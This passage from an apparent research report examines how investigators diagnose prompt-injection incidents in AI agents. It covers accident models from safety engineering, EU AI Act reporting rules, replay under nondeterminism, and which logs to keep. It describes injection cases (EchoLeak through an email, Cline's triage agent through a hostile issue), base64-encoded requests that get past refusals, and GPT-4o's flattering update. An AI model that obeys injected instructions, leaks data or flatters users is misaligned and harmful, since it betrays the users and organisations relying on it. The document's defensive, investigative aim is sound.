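A rerun can measure a hostile instruction's full effect only if it starts before the agent reads that instruction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that changing only what the agent sees leaves any earlier damage in place. If an investigator deletes the instruction from the history after the agent has registered the attacker's key, the key still exists when the agent continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that CAR, CausalFlow, DoVer and REFLECT do not report measurements of how often restored runs agree with the originals.

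Even if an analysis correctly identifies the decision as the cause, the best place for a safeguard may be elsewhere. In the refund example, the call was only a consequence of the model's decision to pay. But ordinary code can block a call or hold it for approval, while nothing comparable can reliably stop a model from making that decision.

Resampling could not reveal that missing approval as a cause, because it changes the agent's decision but not its tools or permissions. The agent's tools mattered in one of DoVer's inconclusive cases, where an agent had to find a reference at the bottom of an article. DoVer told it to go straight there, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair this case and two others that had been inconclusive.

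## The view that incidents come from a chain of design, context and organisation

People decide which tools and permissions an agent has, usually long before an incident. On another view of causation, an investigation has to explain those decisions as well as the hostile text and the agent's response to it. This view comes from safety engineering, where investigators of plane crashes and industrial accidents have learned to distrust explanations that stop at a single cause.

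### Why one cause is rarely enough

Nancy Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argued that the "root cause" of an accident depends on where the analyst stops looking, because every event has earlier events and conditions behind it. Investigators who want to assign blame tend to stop when they reach someone they can blame. Most of the reports Leveson had studied on aerospace accidents involving software blamed somebody, usually the operators, without explaining why the operators had made their mistakes.

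One of Leveson's examples is the crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer took this to mean Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how the request for the Rozo approach led to the pilot typing "R". For example, the captain did not have the other pilot check the entry, and the approach chart identified Rozo as "R" while the computer needed the full name. The computer also did not warn the pilot that the first beacon on its list was not the closest one, and the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers.

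Each of the seven explanations fully accounts for the sequence and leads to a different repair. An airline that accepted only the first would retrain its pilots but keep using the confusing chart.

Fixing only the immediate trigger may also leave a system open to a different one. Before the chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, in 1984, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had eliminated refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. The immediate trigger was that a worker left out one part while washing pipes. Leveson argues that the plant was in such a poor state that something else would have set off an accident without that mistake. Cline's triage agent was similarly exposed. It had a shell and strangers could write part of its prompt, so blocking one hostile issue would not have prevented further attempts through other issues.

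In some accidents, no component fails. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls unchanged if it detected a fault. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. As programmed, it kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

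The leak of internal screenshots through GitHub was similar. An investigator looking for a broken part would have found very little, because the agents had delivered the screenshots developers asked for.

### Two methods from safety engineering

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) describes HFACS, a scheme for classifying the human causes of aviation accidents. Shappell and Wiegmann based it on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which represents weaknesses in an organisation's defences as holes in slices of cheese. They thought Reason had never specified what the holes were, so they used more than 300 naval aviation accidents to work out a list.

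HFACS has four levels, and the investigator works backwards through them from the crash:

- **Unsafe acts** are the crew's errors and violations of rules, such as leaving out a step in a procedure.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** include fatigue, illness and poor communication in the cockpit.
- **Unsafe supervision** includes poor training, badly matched crews and failure to correct a known problem.
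- **Organisational influences** include budgets, working culture and pressure to keep to a schedule.

Shappell and Wiegmann apply the scheme to an airliner that crashed into the Potomac near Washington in 1982. The first officer told the captain that the engine instruments looked wrong, but the captain dismissed this and took off in icing conditions without enough thrust. Under the scheme, the takeoff was an unsafe act. Shappell and Wiegmann suggest that the pairing of the two pilots may have contributed as much to the crash, because a junior officer can find it hard to challenge a domineering captain. The official report did not specifically address that possibility.

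The upper levels of HFACS also fit parts of the Cline case. Khan's warnings went unanswered for more than five weeks, which is close to what HFACS calls failure to correct a known problem.

Leveson's own model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), instead treats safety as a problem of control. A system needs certain constraints to stay safe, and equipment, procedures, managers and regulators all help to enforce them. Investigators identify which constraint was violated and work out why the existing controls did not enforce it.

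The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* show how to apply her approach to an accident. For each person or organisation involved, the analyst records their responsibilities, their unsafe actions, what they believed at the time and the circumstances that made their behaviour seem reasonable.

The slides work through Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short for the aircraft, which had nothing wrong with it. The crew believed they were on the correct runway, and their airport chart did not show how construction had changed the taxi route. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, but Comair left it out of the crew's flight papers. A single tired controller was handling both the tower and the radar. The national air traffic organisation had said only verbally that these jobs should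 be separate, and the local facility had taken this as a preference. An inquiry that ended with pilot error would have missed the problems with the chart, the notice and the staffing.

For a prompt injection, the constraint might be that text from an outsider must not control what happens to internal files. The investigator would then examine everything that should have enforced this constraint, including the filters, the agent's permissions and the vendor's testing before release. The investigator would still have to explain why the model followed the injected instructions, and also why no safeguard contained the effects.

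HFACS and Leveson's method both extend the inquiry to management. HFACS sorts failures into levels, whereas Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. She argues that the analyst's choice of events and links is subjective, and that the resulting explanation tends to leave out interactions between parts that worked correctly.

### A framework for agents

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues adapted ideas from this tradition to AI agents. They divide the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

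System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. They can cause a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors depend on the particular deployment and include the task, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm and result from the other two kinds of factor. Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action.

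The table's examples for system and contextual factors come from Ezell and colleagues. The other four examples apply their definitions to an agent that reads a stranger's email asking for a confidential file.

| Factor | What goes wrong | Example involving an injection |
|---|---|---|
| System | The agent's training, system prompt or scaffolding is inadequate | A security scanner misses malicious instructions in a tool |
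| Contextual | The task, tools or information create a danger | A web page contains text that redirects the agent |
| Cognitive: observation | The agent misses an input or gives it too little attention | It overlooks a label marking the email as external |
| Cognitive: understanding | The agent misjudges what an input means | It takes the stranger's request to be part of the user's task |
| Cognitive: decision | The agent chooses the wrong goal or course of action | It identifies the request as a stranger's and grants it anyway |
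| Cognitive: action | The agent carries out its plan incorrectly | It decides to check with the user but sends the question, with the file attached, to the stranger |

Ezell and colleagues caution that "cognitive" is only an analytic label. They do not assume that agents think as people do, or that an agent's behaviour divides neatly into these four steps. A cognitive error is a visible flaw in the agent's output or actions, and naming it gives the investigator a hypothesis to test.

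The caution matters because different errors can leave the same trace. In the first three cognitive examples, the log might show the same tool call sending the file to the stranger. The agent's recorded reasoning could help tell the errors apart if it is accurate.

The labels are more useful when they reveal a pattern. Some models refuse a malicious request in plain English but comply when the same request is in base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters. Ezell and colleagues describe this as an error of understanding, because the model does not recognise the encoded text as malicious. They compare it to the failure of models that can do a task in English but not in another language. A developer who saw the connection could test other ways of disguising the request instead of only blocking base64.

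Even the company that built a model can find it hard to identify system factors. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesised that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem. If so, the case resembles the accidents Leveson studies, which result from a combination of parts.

The framework covers organisational causes less well. Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS and describe a causal chain from organisational practices to individual error, but none of their three categories covers supervision or management. The framework includes an agent's excessive permissions but not the reasons nobody reviewed them. Cline's unanswered security reports and its failure to revoke the right token would be hard to classify. HFACS or Leveson's work would help an investigator more in explaining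 them.

### The diagnosis of EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. They had only public information, and they separated what it established from what remained unknown.

| Factor | Established from public facts | Unknown or only supposed |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output | How the scaffolding worked and where its limits lay |
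| Contextual | An outsider could place a malicious request in a mailbox that Copilot read | Which other emails would cause the same failure |
| Cognitive | Copilot followed the request | Whether it mistook the request for the user's, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway |

The two possible explanations for Copilot's error call for different remedies. If the model could not tell the email's instructions from the user's, clearer labels on outside text might have helped. If it could tell them apart and still followed the email's, Microsoft would have had to change how the model ranks instructions. Ezell and colleagues would need Copilot's logs and reasoning to decide between them, and Microsoft's records of its changes to judge whether the fix was adequate.

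Public sources supported a fuller diagnosis of the system factors than Ezell and colleagues give. They cite Aim's report, but their assessment leaves out the overly broad list of approved domains that Ravia described there. This omission matters because a shorter list could have blocked the image request. They also refer to "malicious hidden commands", although the email's instructions read like ordinary directions to its recipient.

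The assessment does not cover organisational factors at Microsoft, such as how it tested Copilot before release or why the fix took months. Some of this information was not public, but the framework also had no category that would have prompted Ezell and colleagues to ask about it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act creates two duties to report serious incidents. One applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. The other applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that screen job applicants or assess credit.

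The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The final text of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to report the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to a serious incident, along with a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

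That description suits prompt injection well, because the hostile text is an input and the attack usually has to get past a safeguard. Ezell and colleagues, working from the third draft, complained that the EU had not explained how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to use. The final version mentions inputs and safeguards, which the draft wording they quote did not. This partly answers their complaint about information, but the final version still does not prescribe a method.

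The provider's first report should include the chain of events, but the root cause analysis can come later. The first report is due within two to 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The provider must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The extra time is sensible because early conclusions are often wrong. Cline, for example, told its users that they did not need to take any action, and six days later someone used its stolen token.

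The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, much as a blameless postmortem encourages staff to speak openly. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says it remains to be seen whether the code's principle will hold in practice.

A prompt injection that led to a major theft of data could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. But the code covers only model providers, and its drafters assumed it would apply to between five and 15 companies. A company like Cline, which builds its product on other companies' models, would not normally be among them. It is also uncertain whether every breach qualifies, because the code gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act does not list data theft as such among the four kinds of harm that define a serious incident. Those are death or serious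 harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the Act sets out the reporting duty for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider must normally report within 15 days and investigate without delay. The AI system counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident or malfunction. This test is similar to the one used in counterfactual replay for a single decision, but it also covers indirect effects, such as a doctor's wrong diagnosis after an AI system misreads a scan. In the Commission's draft *Reporting Template* (2025), providers enter "possible root causes /causative factors", so they do not have to settle on one.

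Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples. Cline removed its vulnerable workflows within half an hour of Khan's disclosure. A provider covered by Article 73 could still act quickly, but it would have to notify the authorities first if the change might destroy evidence.

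It has become less clear when Article 73 will take practical effect. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this law postponed the obligations in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not directly cover it. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little effect on those systems before December 2027.

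The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office sole authority over agents and other systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and the office will receive serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help investigations, because one authority could examine both the model and the scaffolding. It would not help in a case like Cline's, where different companies supplied the two.

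Most of the agents in public cases of prompt injection handle office work or code, and would probably not count as high-risk. But if an injection made a recruitment agent leak applicants' files, the strongest argument for reporting it would be that the leak infringed the applicants' fundamental rights. The Commission's draft would require a report on this ground only for a significant interference with rights on a large scale, so the theft of thousands of files might qualify but not the theft of one. The draft also excludes harm that results from a user's unexpected mistakes, but this exclusion should rarely apply to an indirect injection, since the victim may have been using the agent normally.

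A flaw that researchers demonstrate without harming anyone, as Aim did with EchoLeak, would not by itself be a serious incident under either duty. The code calls for information on near misses only when they appear to be connected to a serious incident. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation's reporting systems, by contrast, collect reports of near misses as well as accidents.

### What to fix first

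A framework that only classifies contributing factors does not rank them, so a company that receives a long list still has to decide where to start. In the Cline case, the list would include the triage agent's shell access, the shared cache, the powerful nightly credentials, the unanswered reports and the failed revocation.

Ezell and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. They argue that the categories show each party what it can do. This helps divide the work, but a developer with five possible repairs would still not know which to make first.

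Shappell and Wiegmann offer a better answer, though it requires data from many accidents. If investigators classify them all the same way, they can see which factors recur, direct money to those and later check whether the accidents became less common. By 2000, investigators had applied HFACS to about 1,000 military aviation accidents. Shappell and Wiegmann say this allowed the US Navy and Marine Corps to base their safety measures on data rather than researchers' individual interests. However, they developed HFACS themselves and had only early indications of its benefits. A factor that recurs often is also not necessarily the easiest or most useful to fix.

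Nobody has comparable data on agents. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, which usually lack the details needed to identify causes. Developers have better information about their own products but keep most of it private.

For a single incident, investigators can sometimes rank factors by asking what would have happened without each one. For example, if Cline had acted on Khan's report within three weeks, there would have been no vulnerable workflow for the hostile issue to exploit. Investigators can establish this from the dates without rerunning the agent. They can also test technical factors by experiment. Ma and colleagues gave an agent a better scrolling tool and found that they could then repair its failure.

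Leveson would accept such comparisons only up to a point. She holds that preventing future accidents requires identifying all the factors, and that choosing just one may reveal more about the investigators than about the accident. Her warning also applies to the Cline example, because a quick reply to Khan would have dealt with this flaw but not with whatever led the maintainers to give the agent a shell.

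### Where the categories overlap

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and contextual factors can overlap. Their example is a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour during training. It is part of the system, but it also expresses a goal that comes from the task. They recommend using whichever category best helps to identify a remedy, or both, and argue that classification should not hinder the search for corrective action.

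This reply works well for repairing one product, but less well for comparing incidents, as HFACS does. The framework treats excessive access to tools as a contextual factor, but Cline's maintainers had specified the triage agent's tools in the workflow, so an investigator could reasonably call the shell a system factor. If investigators classified such cases differently, a count of system and contextual factors would partly reflect their habits.

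Shappell and Wiegmann report that repeated tests have shown HFACS to be reliable, but Ezell and colleagues report no such test of their framework. EchoLeak is the only case they analyse in full, and they did not have the logs or reasoning traces needed to test whether two investigators with the same evidence would reach the same diagnosis.

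## Whether a nondeterministic run can be replayed

In a counterfactual replay, the investigator changes one thing and runs the agent again. A different outcome is evidence about that change only if the run would otherwise have gone much as it did before, which is hard to ensure with a language model. Engineers can remove much of the variation on servers they control, but most investigators have to use a provider's servers.

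### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a model repeat its output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes asking an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New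 York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, the 0.1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. If it first subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

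When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical. This contradicted many engineers' assumption that the order varied because a GPU does many calculations at once and they finish unpredictably. The lab traced the variation to the way servers combine requests from many users into batches. The software divides up its long sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. An agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at that moment, which an investigator has no way to reconstruct.

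*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these tiny differences have a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that was almost certain to obey a hostile email will therefore probably obey it again, while one that was about as likely to ignore it may not.

The fix was to rewrite three of the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The rewritten operations were slower, and a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, another program for running models.

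Customers of commercial models still get different outputs from the same prompt. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested whether seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each accessed through two services, gave consistent answers when judging if a medical device's documents met a requirement. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each of the 14 combinations of model and service, five times a day for two days. Every combination gave differing outputs for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Eight combinations rejected a temperature setting of zero, and four ignored it.

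The same model's repeatability could also depend on the service. In one day, Claude Haiku 4.5's output varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service but on two through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent verdicts within each day, but one or two of them changed overnight, so a replay test that succeeds one day may fail the next.

Suzuki's employer sells a system designed to avoid this variation, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the results for commercial models fit other evidence. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports sending 100 identical requests to the same model name at least a day apart. The model returned the same ranking in 78 cases, well below the study's preset threshold of 99.

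With a model on its own server and the batch remedy on, Suzuki got identical outputs even when eight programs sent prompts at once. Without the remedy, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. But moving the complete system to another type of GPU changed 34 of 776 verdicts, so an exact replay may need the original type of hardware as well as the original model.

Agent runs are harder to replay because agents make many decisions in a row. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), if each of *L* decisions has a probability of at most *κ* of recurring, two runs agree on all of them with a probability of at most *κ<sup>L</sup>*. For 50 decisions, that upper limit is 61% when *κ* is 99%, and 8% when *κ* is 95%.

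### What else changes between an incident and a rerun

Investigators can't always tell which model and settings the original run used. In one experiment in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the logs recorded a temperature of zero although the program had not sent any temperature to Anthropic. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, accepted a temperature setting for OpenAI's reasoning models without warning that those models don't support it.

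The recorded model name may be wrong. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that the billing for four of ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick matched a service running a different model, Gemma 4. Some providers also add text before the customer's message, so the application's log may not contain everything the model received.

Models can also become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared eight open models through a commercial provider, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Some of the security disclosures described earlier took longer than that to become public.

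The agent's environment also changes. A web page may have new text, an attacker may have deleted a script (as in the Cline case), and a database may already contain the effects of the incident. Tools and services can fail at random. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), overload errors from Anthropic's service ended 39 of 100 runs with Claude. Someone who saw only the outcomes could have attributed these failures to inconsistent behavior by the model.

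### Restored states, exact replay and distributional replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish several things that people call "replay". One is restoring a state, which means returning everything that affects the next step to its earlier condition, including the files, accounts and databases around the agent and the internal state of the running program.

Exact replay requires the agent to take the same actions from the restored state as it did originally, with chance events, such as a tool failure, happening at the same points. Distributional replay requires only the same spread of outcomes. If the original agent would have leaked a file in 30% of its possible continuations, the restored agent should also leak it in about 30% of reruns, though any one rerun may differ from the original.

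The investigator's claim determines which of these is necessary:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Without the hostile email, this particular run would not have leaked the file | A restored state and exact replay |
| From this step on, the email made a leak more likely | A restored state and distributional replay |
| An agent of this design can leak a file after reading such an email | One successful reproduction |
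| A new check would have blocked the recorded tool call | The recorded call and the code of the check |

Even with exact replay, it is difficult to prove what the agent would have done in a particular run without the email. Deleting the email changes the model's input, so the same random numbers no longer correspond to the same choices. Shah notes that it is hard to hold chance constant across two runs once their contexts differ. Exact replay can still confirm that both runs began from the right place.

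An agreement rate also depends on what the investigator compares. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, an agent handled each of 50 data problems three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, the agent quarantined a faulty trade record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. For a leak, the comparison should include the contents of each call, since an agent can send a file in two runs but to different people.

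The number of reruns also affects how consistent an agent appears. Suppose an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time. An agent whose vendor reports perfect agreement over three runs may therefore be no more consistent than one whose vendor reports disagreement over eight.

### Identical snapshots that did not replay the run

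Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copies restored from the same snapshot can match each other perfectly and still fail to repeat the original run, so comparing copies is not enough to check a snapshot.

The experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent gathers information through tools. A fixed script that knew the correct answers replaced the language model, so any variation had to come from the environment. The 24 states chosen came from six subject areas, at two levels of difficulty, and from one third and two thirds of the way through the task. From each state, the tools failed at random at a rate of either 5% or 20%.

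AgentCE-Bench has no function for saving and restoring a run, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote their own. They checked it with hashes, short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes. The restored copies always had the same hash as the originals. In a separate test, the check detected all 45 small changes they made on purpose.

The snapshot had left out one thing, the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Computers usually draw "random" numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, the seed, and each draw moves the program one place along. If the original run had used 30 numbers by the time of the snapshot, its next tool call would depend on the 31st, but a copy restored with the same seed would start again from the first.

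The table shows in how many of the 24 states the runs diverged.

| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a restored copy | 9 | 20 |
| Original run and a copy restored with its place in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |
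| Final grades, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The five copies diverged from the original run in 38% of states at the lower failure rate and 83% at the higher one. Unrelated random numbers would have produced about 45% and 84%, so using the same seed reduced the divergence very little. The copies agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong state, so a team that compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that its replay was exact.

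Saving the position in the random sequence removed every divergence, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The result is less informative about how often this happens in practice, because the omission was in the researchers' own snapshot code and they chose the 24 states deliberately rather than at random. They added the comparison that gave 9 and 20 after seeing worse results (18 and 24) from a single shared seed, but they disclosed this, and the same repair worked.

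The final grade never changed because the script repeated failed calls until they succeeded. A language model might instead try another tool, give up or invent a result. The same omission could therefore affect a real agent more, though Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this.

Restoring files can also leave out state held in memory. In AppWorld, a second simulated environment, the program kept using its in-memory databases and silently ignored the files that the researchers had restored. Only a comparison of the resulting data revealed the mistake.

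The researchers also ran a small test with a hosted model, at a temperature of 1 and with a fixed seed. They regenerated 56 calls, but 52 no longer had the same input as the original because an early difference had changed the requests that followed. None of the four calls they could compare matched the original, whereas a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. The hosted model's provider may have discarded the seed.

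### The proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp draw on these results and a review of earlier work to propose a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. To count as verified by intervention, such a claim should rest on executed reruns in which the investigator removed the suspected cause, replaced it, or attributed it to a different source. A less demanding method is acceptable if researchers have validated it against such reruns.

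The investigator should report the reruns with a replay certificate, a measured rate at which a restored run agrees with the original. To obtain it, the investigator restores the state, changes nothing and lets the agent continue. For a claim about one run, the certificate gives the rate of exact agreement when chance events are the same. For a claim about likelihood, it shows that the results of restored and original runs differ on a named measure by no more than a margin chosen in advance. The investigator should also show that the comparison can detect a difference, and should use the same provider as in the analysis.

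The unchanged rerun is the most valuable part of the proposal. If an investigator deletes a hostile email and the leak disappears, the email may have caused the leak, or the restoration may have failed. The unchanged rerun helps distinguish these explanations, and it adds little work to the reruns the investigator already needs.

The standard is harder to apply to real incidents than to experiments. A researcher can continue the original system many times to learn its normal spread of outcomes, but an investigator of an incident has only one outcome. If the recorded steps are safe to repeat, the investigator could repeat them to rebuild the state and use the rebuilt state as a reference. Otherwise the certificate would have to come from similar runs that the company tested before the incident.

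A certificate from a small test is also imprecise. Even if 24 randomly chosen states show no divergence, the true divergence rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the standard; they designed a larger experiment to do so but have not run it.

### Many reruns reported with intervals

Shah's Causal Agent Replay uses many reruns and does not guarantee that any of them is exact. It is designed to report how often the rerun agent's actions match the recorded ones, but Shah gives no figure for this. Shah also observed that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

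Suppose an investigator restores an agent to the moment before it read a suspicious email. The agent leaks a file in 14 of 20 reruns with the email and in 1 of 20 without it. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 48% to 85% and 1% to 24%, do not overlap, so the email very probably made a leak more likely.

Such a result can also support a fairly strong claim about whether the email caused the leak in the original run. If the estimates are right, 70 of every 100 runs with the email end in a leak, and only about five of those would have leaked anyway. At least 65 of the 70 leaks would therefore not have happened without the email. If the leak rate without the email were 50%, the same reasoning would show only that at least 20 of the 70 leaks depended on the email, and the investigator could say little about the original one.

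This approach also tolerates some faults that would ruin an exact replay. The missing position in the snapshot experiment would not matter here if every rerun drew fresh random numbers, because the tools would still fail at the same rate. But five reruns with the same seed are one rerun counted five times, so an interval calculated from them would be much too narrow.

More reruns cannot correct a systematic difference from the original conditions. If the provider has updated the model since the incident, 1,000 reruns will give a precise estimate for the wrong model. Unchanged reruns, with the email still in place, are therefore worth including. If the agent never leaks the file in these, the investigator should suspect that the restored conditions differ from the original ones before ruling out the email as the cause.

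For most agents on hosted models, rerunning the agent many times is the only realistic option. This is usually enough for deciding what to fix, since a company needs to know which change would make leaks rarer. It is weaker evidence that one party's text caused a particular loss, especially when the agent sometimes leaks data without that text.

### When the original model can't be rerun

If the model is no longer available, an investigator can still replay its recorded outputs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a fingerprint of the complete request. During a replay, the system returns the stored response to any identical request instead of calling the model. This reproduces what the scaffolding did, which is enough to find many of the scaffolding's faults.

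Once an investigator deletes the hostile email, the model's next request is new, and the recording contains no response to it. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) calls running a hosted agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". The NovaFabric recorder stops with an error if a replay from recorded outputs diverges from the record, so an investigator can't mistake a new run for the old one.

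We can still use recorded outputs to test some repairs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays the events that led to a harmful tool call, then runs a new version of the tool on the recorded request. In one of the six examples, an agent sent an email to too many people, and the repair is a list of permitted recipients. In all six, the test rejected the original code and accepted the repaired version. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and simulated the model, so the results show only that the method works in principle.

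Such a test can show that checking recipients against a list would have blocked the recorded email, which is often what a company most needs to know. It can't show what the agent would have done next, such as looking for another way to send the data. It can also be wrong if the tool depends on something outside the recording, such as the time or the contents of a database.

Other conclusions need no replay. An agent with no way to contact the outside world could not have sent the file, and a page that the agent first opened after the data had left could not have caused the leak. Both conclusions depend on the record being complete. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) notes that a replay can match a record perfectly even if the record omits some of what the agent did.

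An investigator can also try the hostile text on a current model. A success, like Khan's reproduction of the Cline flaw, shows that the attack can work under the test conditions. A failure is much weaker evidence. By Suzuki's calculation, five identical results rule out only a chance above 45% that a run gives a different result, and the same calculation lowers that threshold to 14% for 20 identical results. An agent that obeys a hostile email one time in ten could still ignore it in all 20 tests.

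The investigator can then report that the email reached the agent before the leak, that it contained a request for the file that leaked, and that similar text has worked in tests. These facts can make a strong circumstantial case that the email caused the leak, but the investigator is still inferring that this agent would have kept the file private without it.

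## Which records an investigation needs and who may see them

Even a circumstantial case needs records of what the agent read and what it sent. Many products record less than an investigator would want. Companies also have reasons to withhold the most complete records, which can contain private data and trade secrets.

### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues ask for three groups of records. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffolding, such as a filter. System documentation describes how developers built and changed the agent, and in severe cases investigators would also get access to the system itself. Tool information describes what each tool could do and what happened when the agent used it.

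They recommend that an incident report include only the less sensitive material, and that developers and deployers (the companies that put an agent into use) keep the rest and share it with investigators on request. The table shows how this applies to an agent that has leaked a file.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request and content the agent read | Did hostile text reach the model, or did the user ask for the transfer? | Redacted extracts | Full text |
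| Scaffolding logs | Did a filter miss the hostile text or the outgoing data? | Redacted extracts | Inputs and outputs of every component |
| Model's reasoning | Did the model mistake the text for the user's request, or recognise it and comply? | Redacted extracts | Full text |
| Tool calls and results | What left, and where did it go? | Results that reveal nothing about the user | All calls, results and errors |
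| Model version and settings | Can anyone rebuild the conditions? | Exact version, temperature, random seed | Access to the same version |
| Change logs | Did a recent update introduce the weakness? | Links to public documentation | Changes to training and scaffolding |
| Tool access | Did the agent have more access than the task needed? | What the tool can do and reach | Whose credentials the agent used |

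Separate logs for each component matter because a record of the conversation alone may not show where a safeguard failed. If a filter flagged a hostile email but the scaffolding passed it to the model anyway, the filter's log would show that the filter had worked and that the fault occurred later.

Some evidence is not in the activity log. A browser agent's log may consist of page snapshots, which would not show whether the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The user may also be the only person who knows what permissions the agent had or what software was on the computer, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users for these details.

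Ezell and colleagues derived this list from the possible causes in their framework. It is a good guide to which records could matter, but it does not rank them by how much investigators use them, which a company with limited storage would also want to know.

### What OpenClaw leaves on a computer

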